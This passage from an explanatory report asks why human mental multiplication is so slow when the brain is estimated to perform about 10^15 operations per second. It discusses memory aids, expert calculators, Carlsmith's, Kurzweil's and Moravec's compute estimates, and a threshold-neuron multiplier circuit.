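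The best support for the timing comes from monkeys. In one experiment, a monkey had to trace a curve with its attention to find a coloured marker, then search for a larger disc of the same colour. Neurons in its visual cortex began to respond more strongly to the curve after 192 milliseconds and to the disc after 435, so the second operation followed the first by about 240 milliseconds. Researchers have also recorded brain activity organised in steps of 150 to 250 milliseconds when people or monkeys keep something in working memory. None of these experiments involved multiplication, and the model was only a sketch when it appeared.

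A later model, *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*, simulates adding two to a number and comparing the result with five. In the simulation, a number that doesn't reach the network's shared workspace has only a brief, local effect. This fits the finding that people can't chain operations on digits they haven't consciously seen.

Neurons are noisy, and in a long calculation small errors would build up from step to step. The threshold removes much of this noise by making the brain wait for enough support before committing to one result, but the wait slows each cycle down. A digital circuit similarly rounds every voltage to a 0 or a 1, though it does so in far less than a millionth of a second.

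If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, each 200-millisecond cycle contains 2 × 10^14 of them (own calculation). Zylberberg and colleagues conjecture that the parallel work within a cycle makes up for its length. That may be true when the brain is recognising a face or assessing a scene, but during a multiplication it may use the whole cycle only to select a single product, such as 56.

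The model also fits poorly with the fastest mental calculators unless they add several columns in one cycle, because they complete an elementary step in about 75 milliseconds, which is less than the shortest cycle.

### Photographs as memory

In practice, working memory limits how long the numbers in a mental multiplication can be, even if a person works slowly, one step at a time. Andrew Drucker, then a doctoral student at MIT, showed how much depends on storage by devising a method that replaces working memory with the ability to recognise photographs (Drucker, *Multiplying 10-digit numbers using Flickr*).

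People can recognize thousands of pictures they have seen only briefly. In a 1973 experiment, people looked at 10,000 photographs for five seconds each over five days. They then saw pairs of photographs, one old and one new, and picked the old one 83% of the time. Since a guess is right half the time, they had retained about 6,600 of the pictures.

Drucker's method uses ten unfamiliar photographs, numbered 0 to 9, for each digit he needs to store. To store a 4, he looks carefully at photograph 4. To read the digit back, he looks through all ten and finds the one that is familiar. He never moves or marks the photographs, so the information is only in his memory.

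With this method, a person would calculate 47 × 68 by the usual written procedure. The person works out 8 × 7 = 56, looks at photograph 6 in the first set and keeps the carried 5 on the fingers of one hand. Next, 8 × 4 + 5 = 37, so the person looks at photograph 7 in the second set and photograph 3 in the third, which completes the row 376. Multiplying 47 by 6 gives 282, which is stored in three more sets as a second row. The person then recognises the digits column by column, adds them and stores the answer in another four sets. This takes ten sets, or 100 photographs, in total (own calculation).

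In June 2011 Drucker used it to multiply 9,883,603,368 by 4,288,997,768 and got the right 20-digit answer at his first attempt. He had practised twice on five-digit numbers and says his memory is ordinary and untrained. He split the problem into four products of five-digit numbers to keep the procedure manageable, then added the results.

The calculation took about seven hours plus breaks. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 199 elementary steps by the counting rule used for the records, so Drucker needed about two minutes per step. That is about 60 times as long as the two seconds assumed for 47 × 68 (own calculation). The photographs made a larger calculation possible but did not speed up any part of it. He still had to recall every product and add every column himself, and reading back a digit could mean looking at ten pictures. He believed an average person could do it much faster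 with practice, but champions in mental arithmetic multiply ten-digit numbers in minutes without photographs.

A number base larger than ten would not help much. Drucker discusses the idea in his answers to readers of *Force multiplier*, a blog post by his supervisor, Scott Aaronson. With 100 photographs per set, one look stores two decimal digits instead of one, but reading them back can take 100 looks instead of 20 (own calculation).

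Drucker told the same readers that the main danger at ten digits was losing his place in the procedure or looking at the wrong picture, rather than failing to store the numbers. He thought this would probably have defeated him at 15 digits without more practice, and suggested using further photographs to record his current position. Working memory therefore has to hold both the numbers and the person's place in the calculation, and both demands limit how large a calculation a person can do.

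Aaronson thinks the method is probably the most convincing demonstration that a person without pencil and paper can solve any problem that a computer can solve efficiently. One reader objected that memory for pictures is finite too, and Drucker agreed but said that nobody has yet found its limit. In principle, then, a person can imitate a universal computer fairly well, and Moravec's comparison is so lopsided mainly because of the difference in speed.

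### Prodigies and abacus users

The German mental calculator Rüdiger Gamm seems to have found a similar solution without the photographs. He was bad at arithmetic at school and took it up at about 20, when he came across a rule for finding the weekday of any date. He then trained up to four hours a day for a television competition, and memorised tables of squares, cubes and roots and many short cuts. After some practice he could solve problems such as 68 × 76 in about five seconds. If he used all seven elementary steps, that is 1.4 steps per second (own calculation). Two-digit squares took him just over a second because he remembered them.

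In 2001 researchers published PET scans of Gamm and six non-experts. Gamm used many of the same brain regions as the others, but he also used several that they did not, including parts of the right frontal lobe and the right parahippocampal gyrus, a region deep in the temporal lobe. These regions help people remember particular events. The researchers concluded that Gamm stores intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieves them when he needs them, much as a computer moves data to its disk when its fast memory is full.

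Gamm's other test results fit this explanation. He could repeat back 11 digits, compared with 7 for the others, but his span for letters was normal. If he had a larger working memory in general, he should have been better with letters too. Still, this is a study of one man, and the scans can't show whether the extra regions made him fast or came into use because he had trained so much.

Ordinary people can become much faster with training, as two undergraduates did after practising mental multiplication for at least 175 hours over three years. They improved through better memory and better methods, not just faster recall of single products.

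People who have trained on a Japanese abacus can learn to calculate without it by imagining the beads moving. Each column stands for one digit and has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. To add 420 to 2,720, the user has to add 4 to a hundreds column that already shows 7. The column can't hold 11, so the user takes away 6 and adds one bead in the thousands column, which leaves 3 thousands and 1 hundred. Adding 2 in the tens column gives 3,140.

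Mental abacus users picture the running total as beads, and they carry by imagining a movement they have practised thousands of times. They don't have to repeat the total silently while recalling the next fact, so they have less to forget. The PET study suggests that most people hold the digits as a picture, and abacus users take this further. But they still have to finish each movement before making the next.

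### How much of the brain takes part

As defined at the start, f is the fraction of the brain's operations that go to the calculation. Brain scans show increased activity during calculation in parietal and premotor cortex, parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, the insula and the cerebellum. Dividing the total size of these regions by the size of the brain is not a reliable measure of f, because a scan shows only differences between two conditions. For example, regions that recognise digits are essential to the task, but they largely disappear from the result when the comparison is with reading digits.

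The size of an active region in a brain scan also depends on how large a change researchers require before they count a point as active. A lower threshold makes the region look larger, even though the brain activity is the same. Each point averages over a huge number of neurons, most of which may have nothing to do with the multiplication.

Some regions become less active. *The calculating brain* scanned people as they checked arithmetic and found that every participant had less activity in the angular and supramarginal gyri, two neighbouring regions of the parietal lobe, than when judging the size of numbers or doing a control task. Researchers had long linked these regions to arithmetic, and the drop doesn't rule out that they contribute. It may mean that the brain stopped doing something else there, in which case counting only the increases gives the wrong share.

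Measuring energy use avoids the problem of drawing boundaries, because it covers the whole brain. Hard mental work raises the brain's energy use by only a few per cent over rest. If the rise were 5%, all of it went to the multiplication, and every operation used the same energy, f would be about 0.05, leaving 10^14 operations for each elementary step (own calculation). Neither of these assumptions about how the energy is used is safe. A resting person daydreams, remembers and plans, and arithmetic probably replaces some of that activity without changing the total, in which case 5% is too low. It could also be too high, because effort and alertness use energy that doesn't go to the calculation itself.

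Counting the neurons that are active at once is also difficult, because the count depends on how long a period "at once" covers. Suppose cortical neurons fire at random about twice a second, the background rate in *The Brain's Router*. About 0.2% of them fire in any one millisecond, about 2% in ten milliseconds, and about 86% in a full second (own calculation). If every neuron that fires during a 14-second calculation counts as active, the total includes practically all of them, even those that control posture.

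A neuron's firing does not show that it helped with the multiplication. Volk and Parhami describe neurons that fire strongly for the number three and weakly for two and four, so when a person sees a three, the silence of the neurons for eight is also informative. When groups of neurons compete to select a rule, the losing groups also contribute to the choice, because their inhibition delays the winner until it has enough support. Whether to count the losing groups depends on what one means by working on the multiplication.

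The gap remains for any plausible value of f, the share of the brain's operations that go to the multiplication. Even if that share is only a thousandth, the multiplication uses about as many operations per second as a hundred personal computers perform (own calculation).

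## Where the figure of 10^15 operations per second comes from

Published figures for how many operations per second a brain performs are estimates, because nobody has measured it. Researchers multiply a few quantities they can measure or guess, usually in one of two ways. The mechanistic method estimates how much computation it would take to model neurons and synapses closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method takes the number of operations a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. If the two methods agree, 10^15 is less likely to be badly wrong.

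### Counting signals at synapses

The simplest estimate treats every connection between neurons as a small calculator. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, multiplied three numbers:

- 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each = 100 trillion (10^14) connections
- 10^14 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

The 200 seems to be a maximum rather than an average. In a later version of the count, he gave each connection a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows at most 200 signals per second. For copying a particular person's personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to capture how signals interact inside a neuron, and his estimate rose to 10^19.

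In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) suggested measuring the brain's computation in synapse operations, because he thought neither MIPS nor megaflops (millions of FLOP/s) suited it. If 10^15 synapses each operate about ten times a second, the total is about 10^16 operations per second. He also made an estimate from the energy a spike uses as it travels and the number of synapses it meets on the way, which gave about 2 × 10^15.

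Carlsmith found nine estimates of this type, published between 1989 and 2017. Besides Kurzweil's and Merkle's, they include estimates by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. The table shows their inputs next to Carlsmith's.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Counted for each signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
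| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10^16 |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1 bit | 10^14 bits |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | about 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14–10^15 | 0.1–1 | 1–100 FLOPs | 10^13–10^17 |

Tegmark's version gives the figure of 10^15 most directly. Freitas then divided his 10^14 bits by 64, the number of bits a supercomputer uses to store one number, and got about 10^12 FLOP/s. The same multiplication has produced results five orders of magnitude apart, mostly because people assumed different synapse counts and firing rates.

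These estimates all assume that signals at synapses are the right thing to count. Carlsmith points out that if this basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. Some were also rather casual. The engineer Carver Mead multiplied 10^16 synapses by ten pulses per second and reported 10^16 operations per second, but the product is 10^17.

### How often neurons fire

The firing rates in the table range from 0.1 to 200 per second, a factor of 2,000, so this input needs the most care. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. The true average may be lower than these recordings suggest, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all.

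Energy use gives a firmer limit on the average firing rate, since every spike consumes energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He estimated the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all tend to understate the energy a spike takes. If he is right, the rate of two spikes per second assumed earlier for counting active neurons was also too high.

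Carlsmith relies mainly on this energy argument and assumes 0.1 to 1 spike per second, although the experts he consulted tended to assume 1 to 10. At his rates, Kurzweil's 100 trillion connections would carry 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second, which is 200 to 2,000 times fewer than Kurzweil's total (own calculation). Carlsmith allows for up to ten times as many synapses, so he gets 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second.

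### The cost of modelling a spike

To convert spikes into FLOP/s, Carlsmith estimates how many FLOPs a computer would use to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse. In the simplest model, the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can reproduce this with one low-precision addition. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers, which can take 256 values, would be precise enough, compared with the 32-bit numbers used in standard FLOPs.

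Real synapses are messier. The same spike may release chemicals on one occasion and not on the next, and the channels in the receiving neuron take time to open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOPs for the way a synapse's response rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOPs as his upper figure, to cover this and leave some room for things he may have missed. The two ends of his range are then:

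- 10^13 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- 10^15 spikes per second × 100 FLOPs = 10^17 FLOP/s

The figure of 10^15 counts an operation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, even though almost nothing happens at most synapses in any given millisecond.

The model also has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a computer may have to update each neuron every millisecond, which would offset the smaller number. The amount of computation depends heavily on the neuron model. For 100 billion neurons, the simple units used in artificial neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between units) would need about 10^13 FLOP/s. A spiking model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich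 would need about 10^15. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, would need about 10^17, which Carlsmith thinks is more than enough.

A much higher number comes from a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to predict the behaviour of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers of units, which took about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. At that rate per neuron, the whole brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a far smaller network was enough.

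Carlsmith takes this seriously but doesn't give it much weight, because it was a single study, unpublished at the time, and its authors thought that a smaller network might exist. He also points out that a system can be hard to predict without being able to compute much. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, for example, but nobody can use the hurricane to run calculations. Likewise, the amount of computation needed to model a whole brain doesn't show what sums the brain can do.

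Learning requires additional computation, since it changes the strength of synapses. With the usual training method for artificial networks, each step takes about twice as much computation as running the network. Several experts thought a similar factor was reasonable for the brain, but there is no agreed model of how brains learn. Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would cover both signalling and learning, and that other processes, such as signals from non-neuronal cells, would add comparatively little.

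On a logarithmic scale, 10^15 is the middle of that range. For a person who completes 0.5 elementary steps per second, the range corresponds to 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^17 operations per step (own calculation).

These numbers are uncertain because it is hard to be confident about which details of a neuron a model can leave out. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of its connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith was writing, nobody had simulated a worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information.

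Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, but he isn't a neuroscientist and didn't try to find a representative sample. He suspects that the people he interviewed leaned towards lower estimates. Some of them assumed that a simple model was adequate until someone showed otherwise, while others assumed that all of the neuron's chemistry mattered until someone showed that it didn't.

### A check from the retina

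Another estimate starts from the retina, because researchers know roughly what it does and can measure both the light that enters and the spikes that leave. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes the retina as a sheet of tissue less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, with about 100 million neurons. Signals pass from light-sensitive cells through layers of other neurons to about a million ganglion cells, whose output fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre signals differences in light within one small patch of the image, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (a movement).

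Programs for robot vision detect edges and movements too, so Moravec could put a price on the retina's work:

- 1 million patches × 10 images per second = 10 million detections per second
- 10 million detections × 100 instructions each = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

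The result is within a factor of ten of 10^15, which is impressive for a calculation that doesn't count synapses or spikes. But scaling by size is a weak step, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, where neurons are much more densely packed. The retina has about a thousandth of the brain's 100 billion neurons in a hundred-thousandth of the volume. Scaling by the number of neurons instead gives only 10^12 instructions per second for the whole brain (own calculation).

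The figure of 100 instructions per detection could also be too low, because the retina may do more than detect edges and movement. Some artificial neural networks that predict the spikes of real ganglion cells use at least 10^7 FLOP/s for each cell. At that rate, a million ganglion cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina, and his scaling by size would put the brain at 10^18 FLOP/s (own calculation). However, the networks' designers aimed for accurate predictions rather than efficient computation, and Carlsmith considers these networks even weaker evidence than the other functional estimates.

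Moravec's estimate assumes efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not a model of every neuron. It comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a cell that can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second.

Moravec supported the estimate with a comparison to the chess computer Deep Blue and with the rule that computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain has 100 million megabytes, which matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS. The memory comparison is a fairly weak check because the rule reflects what computer buyers find convenient, and Moravec mentions exceptions, such as security cameras that store a lot of data and process it slowly.

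Carlsmith lists two other functional estimates, published by Kurzweil in 2005, that start from other parts of the brain. One uses a program that locates the source of a sound, written by the engineer Lloyd Watts and his colleagues. Matching human performance at this task takes about 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so multiplying by 1,000 gives 10^14 for the whole brain. If those regions contain 1% of the neurons, the estimate falls to 10^13 (own calculation). The other estimate uses a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which took 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. Scaling this up to 100 billion neurons gives 10^15.

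In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a similar comparison using programs that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text. He concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity.

Kurzweil took the agreement between his estimates as confirmation and rounded up to 10^16 to be safe. The exact number mattered little to him because he wanted to forecast when computers would catch up with brains. Computers were improving so quickly that, he calculated, they would catch up only about eight years later if he had underestimated the brain by a factor of a thousand.

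The agreement between the two methods is evidence against an error as large as ten orders of magnitude, but much weaker evidence against an error of two or three, because each functional estimate depends on a judgement about what a brain region does and how much of the brain it represents. Carlsmith treats the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that his range is not far too low, and gives less weight to functional estimates in general.

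Physics also sets an upper limit, because Landauer's principle implies that erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts could therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second (own calculation). Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, published a limit about twice as high because he used a lower value for the minimum energy. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but it is one reason he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

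### Enough, required or equivalent

Carlsmith claims only that 10^15 operations per second is probably enough to do what the brain does. An estimate of 10^15 could also mean that less would not be enough, or that the brain is somehow "equivalent" to a computer of that size.

More precisely, he is asking how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He defines a task by its inputs and outputs, such as a description of a software problem and, within an hour, code that solves it. How the computer gets from one to the other doesn't matter, and neither does whether it is conscious. He assumes that it has enough memory and moves data quickly enough to keep its processors from sitting idle.

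The computer also needs the right software. In 2020, a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could perform roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them could reach 10^15 (own calculation), but nobody knew how to make them do everything a person can do.

Carlsmith's methods estimate the computation used by the brain or by existing programs, so they don't give the minimum a task requires. Other ways of doing the same task may need much less. In an extreme case, mental arithmetic, a computer that modelled the whole brain of someone working out 47 × 68 would use about 10^16 FLOPs, while a pocket calculator needs a single multiplication. Either is enough to get the answer, so the minimum can't be inferred from the larger figure.

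The computer scientist Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks about as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. If so, a brain-based estimate would be close to the computation those tasks require. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, and multiplication clearly isn't one of those tasks.

He also does not assume that the brain performs FLOPs. The brain has no standard clock, its signals are noisy and partly analogue, and its memory works differently from a computer's. These differences do not matter for his purposes as long as some number of FLOPs can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. When he assigns one FLOP to a spike, he means that a computer can represent the spike's effect with one addition.

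Equivalence is harder to define. In Carlsmith's bridge comparison, nobody can say how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to until the question is more specific. It could mean the fewest bricks that would carry the same traffic, or the number needed for a brick bridge of the same design. The same problem arises in finding a computer equivalent to the brain. If the computer has to work in a brain-like way, somebody has to decide how brain-like, and a stricter standard gives a larger number. If it only has to be something that engineers could realistically build and train, the answer depends on what they can discover.

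Moravec defined his rating as a minimum, the power of the smallest universal computer that could mimic the brain. At best, his derivation shows how much power would be enough, because the 100 instructions per detection are what robot vision programs used in the 1990s, and a more efficient program might need ten. Kurzweil reached 2 × 10^16 by counting events in the brain and treating each one as a calculation. That many calculations would be enough only if one calculation captures everything that matters about a signal.

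The factor E, by which an estimate overstates the brain's true rate of operations, makes sense for Kurzweil's count but doesn't really apply to Carlsmith's figure. His figure is a budget, which can be a thousand times larger than necessary and still be enough. Refuting him would require showing that 10^15 operations per second is too few.

### Human calculation is not an input

None of these estimates depends on how fast people calculate. Kurzweil used the number of neurons, the connections per neuron and a signalling speed. Carlsmith used the number of synapses, the firing rate and the operations per spike. Moravec used the number of detections the retina makes, the instructions needed for each one and the size of the brain. Moravec does rate human calculation, but only to compare it with the finished estimate.

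Slow calculation could therefore count against an estimate only by casting doubt on one of its inputs, and it is hard to see which. Anatomists count synapses under a microscope and Lennie derived firing rates from the brain's energy supply, so neither input depends on how well people do arithmetic.

Carlsmith's review comes closest to an argument from slowness when it discusses how much information goes in and out. Markus Meister, who later wrote with Jieyu Zheng about the limit of 10 bits per second, told Carlsmith that people tend to overestimate how sophisticated human tasks are, since various kinds of movement convey only about 10 to 40 bits per second. Other experts made a similar point about single neurons, which they thought receive and send too little information to do anything very complicated in between.

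Carlsmith thought this might well be a good argument, but he couldn't turn it into a number. Some problems are short to state and have short answers, yet take an enormous amount of work. Finding the two prime factors of RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took computers around 900 years of processor time, or roughly 6 × 10^19 clock cycles (own calculation). Brains don't seem to be factoring large numbers, but a low rate of answers is not enough to show that little computation went into them.

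## Why the brain's operations cannot be redirected to sums

No estimate of the brain's computing power uses slow sums as an input, but they might still count against the result. The objection goes like this:

1. A machine's power is what people can get it to compute.
2. People can get a brain to compute about one elementary step per second.
3. So the brain's power is about one operation per second, and the figure of 10^15 is wrong.

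The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is safe to accept and, if anything, overstates the brain's ability. In *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, Moravec (1998) puts human general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one computer instruction per second.

The economist William Nordhaus arrived at an even lower figure in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares machines with a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. By the counting rule used for the records, that person completes 1.3 steps per second in addition and 0.6 in multiplication, about the same as the adults in the laboratory studies (own calculation). Nordhaus rated the VAX 11-780, the computer that by convention defines one million instructions per second (MIPS), as about 150 million times as powerful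 as a person. At that ratio, a person does the equivalent of one instruction every two and a half minutes (own calculation). An instruction takes a person so much longer than an elementary step partly because computers work with longer numbers. Nordhaus took some of his data on manual calculation from Moravec, so his figure isn't independent of Moravec's.

### Imitation in one direction

Moravec rejects the first premise, which holds for universal computers but not for machines built for one job. A programmer can apply any of a universal computer's instructions to any number in its memory, so a computer that performs a billion additions per second in one program can do so in another.

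His best example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its special-purpose chips processed chess moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS computer, but its general-purpose power was only 1,000 MIPS. By the first premise, Deep Blue was a 1,000-MIPS machine, but an ordinary 1,000-MIPS computer would have been 3,000 times too slow at chess to replace it.

Animals are a more extreme case, since most can't do general-purpose calculation at all. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (*Scientific American*, 2008) estimates that a robot would need about 10,000 MIPS to match a guppy's mental power, but the objection implies a rating of zero for the guppy.

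Moravec's rating measures how hard it is for a computer to imitate the brain, so it doesn't show how well the brain could imitate a computer. The cartoonist Randall Munroe made the comparison in both directions in a column reprinted in Kekenet's *《那些古怪又让人忧心的问题》第27期*. Citing Moravec, he writes that a person working through a computer's benchmark tests with pencil and paper completes one instruction every minute and a half. At that rate, a mid-range phone calculates about 70 times faster than the world's entire population.

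Munroe calls this a silly way to measure people and, in a passage that Kekenet also carries, reverses the test by asking how much hardware it takes to match a brain. Based on a 2013 brain simulation on Japan's K supercomputer, he estimates that matching the complexity of one brain takes 10^15 transistors. By that measure, all the world's logic circuits combined did not match one brain until 1988. Computers therefore look weak when they have to imitate brains, just as people do when they have to imitate computers.

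The rating also assumes programs that imitate groups of neurons rather than single ones. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) says that a program that replaced larger parts of the brain would need less computing power but would be harder to write.

Every pocket calculator already contains that harder program for arithmetic. The rating of 10^14 instructions per second also covers everything else people do, most of which happens without conscious steps. If sums were the only human behaviour worth imitating, the rating would be tiny and the objection would be right. In a debate published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), Moravec told the economist Robin Hanson that most intuitive intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second. He thought early AI researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to skim off the conscious surface.

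Moravec estimates that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of one specialised for a task. If the brain is specialised, it could have a tenth or less of the machinery its rating suggests, which would make the rating less impressive.

If slow arithmetic can't refute the estimate, some other evidence should be able to. Moravec accepts this in Scientific American. He writes that the assumption behind his forecast would be wrong if robots with enough computing power to match the whole brain still lacked some human or animal skill. This test is imperfect because a robot could also fail for lack of the right program.

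### The same gap inside a computer

Even a universal computer gives its users only a small part of what its components could do. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, calculated this for the PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research. His measure, designed to apply to any machine, is the number of equally likely states the machine could move to next, expressed in bits, divided by the time the move takes.

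In one microsecond, the PDP-10 could carry out one of 32 instructions, using one of 16 accumulators (fast storage for numbers) and one of about 262,000 memory locations. That is 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits of choice. But different instructions often lead to the same result, so Moravec corrected for this and arrived at about 8.5 bits per microsecond, or 8.5 × 10^6 bits per second.

He then considered the components. If the processor consists of 100,000 devices that can each switch in a tenth of a microsecond, they could reach 10^12 bits per second if an engineer rewired them for a single task. In the microsecond that one instruction takes, the devices could switch a million times in total, but the programmer gets 8.5 bits (own calculation). While the machine adds two numbers, much of its circuitry is either idle or busy fetching or decoding the instruction.

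Most users got far less than 8.5 × 10^6, because they shared the machine and wrote in more convenient languages. The least efficient arrangement in the table uses an interpreter, a program that reads another program and carries it out piece by piece. The shares in the last column are this report's own calculations.

| How the PDP-10 is used | Bits per second | Share of what the devices could do |
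|---|---|---|
| Devices rewired for one task | 10^12 | All |
| Programmed in its own instructions | 8.5 × 10^6 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Shared with other users | 10^6 | 1 in a million |
| Shared, in a fairly efficient high-level language | 10^5 | 1 in 10 million |
| Shared, under an interpreter | 10^4 | 1 in 100 million |

Moravec encountered this problem in his own work on robot vision. A PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to apply one simple filter to a picture of a million points, and he estimated that matching human vision would take 100,000 such machines. He thought far fewer would have been enough, perhaps only one, if he could have taken PDP-10s apart and rewired their components for the job.

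People accepted this loss on the PDP-10 because writing a new program was much easier than building a new machine. Nobody took the loss to mean that the machine's transistors were slow. Moravec describes the choice as a trade-off in which the more efficiently a design runs, the longer it takes to produce.

A person multiplying 47 by 68 is in roughly the position of the user in the last row. The brain's connections are fixed during the calculation, and the person has to find each rule, fetch the digits it applies to and carry it out, much as an interpreter does. The analogy is rough because the brain wasn't built to run an interpreter.

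The figure of 10^12 is also an upper limit that no useful circuit would reach, because it assumes that every device switches unpredictably at every opportunity. Moravec made the same assumption about the brain in that essay. He assumed that each of 40 billion neurons could change state every millisecond, and got 4 × 10^13 bits per second. But a neuron that fires about once a second is silent in nearly every millisecond, so it is very predictable and conveys only about 11 bits per second. Together, 40 billion such neurons convey about 5 × 10^11 bits per second (own calculation).

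With that caution, the PDP-10 shows that a gap of five to eight orders of magnitude between the rate at which components operate and the rate at which the user gets results is normal for a computer. The brain's gap is about fifteen, which leaves about seven to ten orders of magnitude to explain.

### Two rewired brains

Moravec twice imagined rewiring a brain, as he had imagined rewiring the PDP-10. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), a mad computer designer uses a future surgical tool to rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations per second. Together they do 10^12 calculations per second, a million times as many as the one-MIPS computers that AI researchers used for decades. Moravec says that with the brain's present wiring, tens of billions of neurons in the vision and motor systems can barely process one digit a second.

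Moravec rates the brain at 10^14 instructions per second, so it is odd that a brain surgically rewired only for arithmetic would manage just 10^12. The rewired brain would be a hundred times slower than the computer needed to imitate an ordinary one.

The circuits would also have to be very small. A brain of 100 billion neurons has only ten for each circuit (own calculation).

In Scientific American, Moravec imagines a second rewired brain, this time with only a few neurons rearranged. He writes that people use "hundreds of billions of neurons to do in minutes" what hundreds of them, specially arranged to calculate, could do in milliseconds. "Hundreds of billions" must be a slip or an exaggeration, since the whole brain has only about 100 billion neurons. The rest of the claim is precise enough to test by designing the circuit and counting its parts.

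### A multiplier made of neurons

The design below is this report's own, but its layout is standard in electronics. It uses threshold units, the simplest model of a neuron. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and fires if the total reaches a threshold.

The circuit works in binary, where every digit is 0 or 1, and a unit that fires stands for a 1. Eight binary digits are enough for any number up to 255. In binary, 47 is 101111 and 68 is 1000100.

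The first step, as in long multiplication on paper, is to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other. The product of two binary digits is 1 only if both are 1, so a unit with two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 2 can compute it. Multiplying two eight-digit binary numbers takes 8 × 8 = 64 of these AND units. For 47 × 68, only ten of them fire, because 47 has five ones in binary and 68 has two.

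The second job is to add up the columns. An adder takes two or three digits from the same column and produces a sum digit and a carry, using two threshold units:

- The carry unit fires if at least two of the digits are 1.
- The sum unit counts the digits that are 1, subtracts 2 if the carry unit has fired, and fires if at least 1 is left.

If all three digits are 1, for example, the carry unit fires. The sum unit is left with 3 − 2 = 1 and fires too, so the result is binary 11, or three. The circuit needs 56 adders. To multiply 47 by 68, they add just two rows, 188 and 3,008, to get 3,196.

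The total is 64 + 2 × 56 = 176 units, so "hundreds" of neurons is about right. Each AND unit has two incoming connections, each of the 48 three-digit adders has seven, and each of the 8 two-digit adders has five, for a total of 504 connections. If each connection carries one signal, the multiplication takes about 500 synaptic operations, compared with the brain's 1.4 × 10^16 for the same sum.

"Milliseconds" is more doubtful. The adders depend on each other's results, and the slowest digit of the answer requires 22 units to fire one after another. At 5 to 10 milliseconds per stage, which seems reasonable for neurons, the multiplication would take 0.11 to 0.22 seconds. At the one millisecond per change of state that Moravec assumed in 1976, it would take 22 milliseconds.

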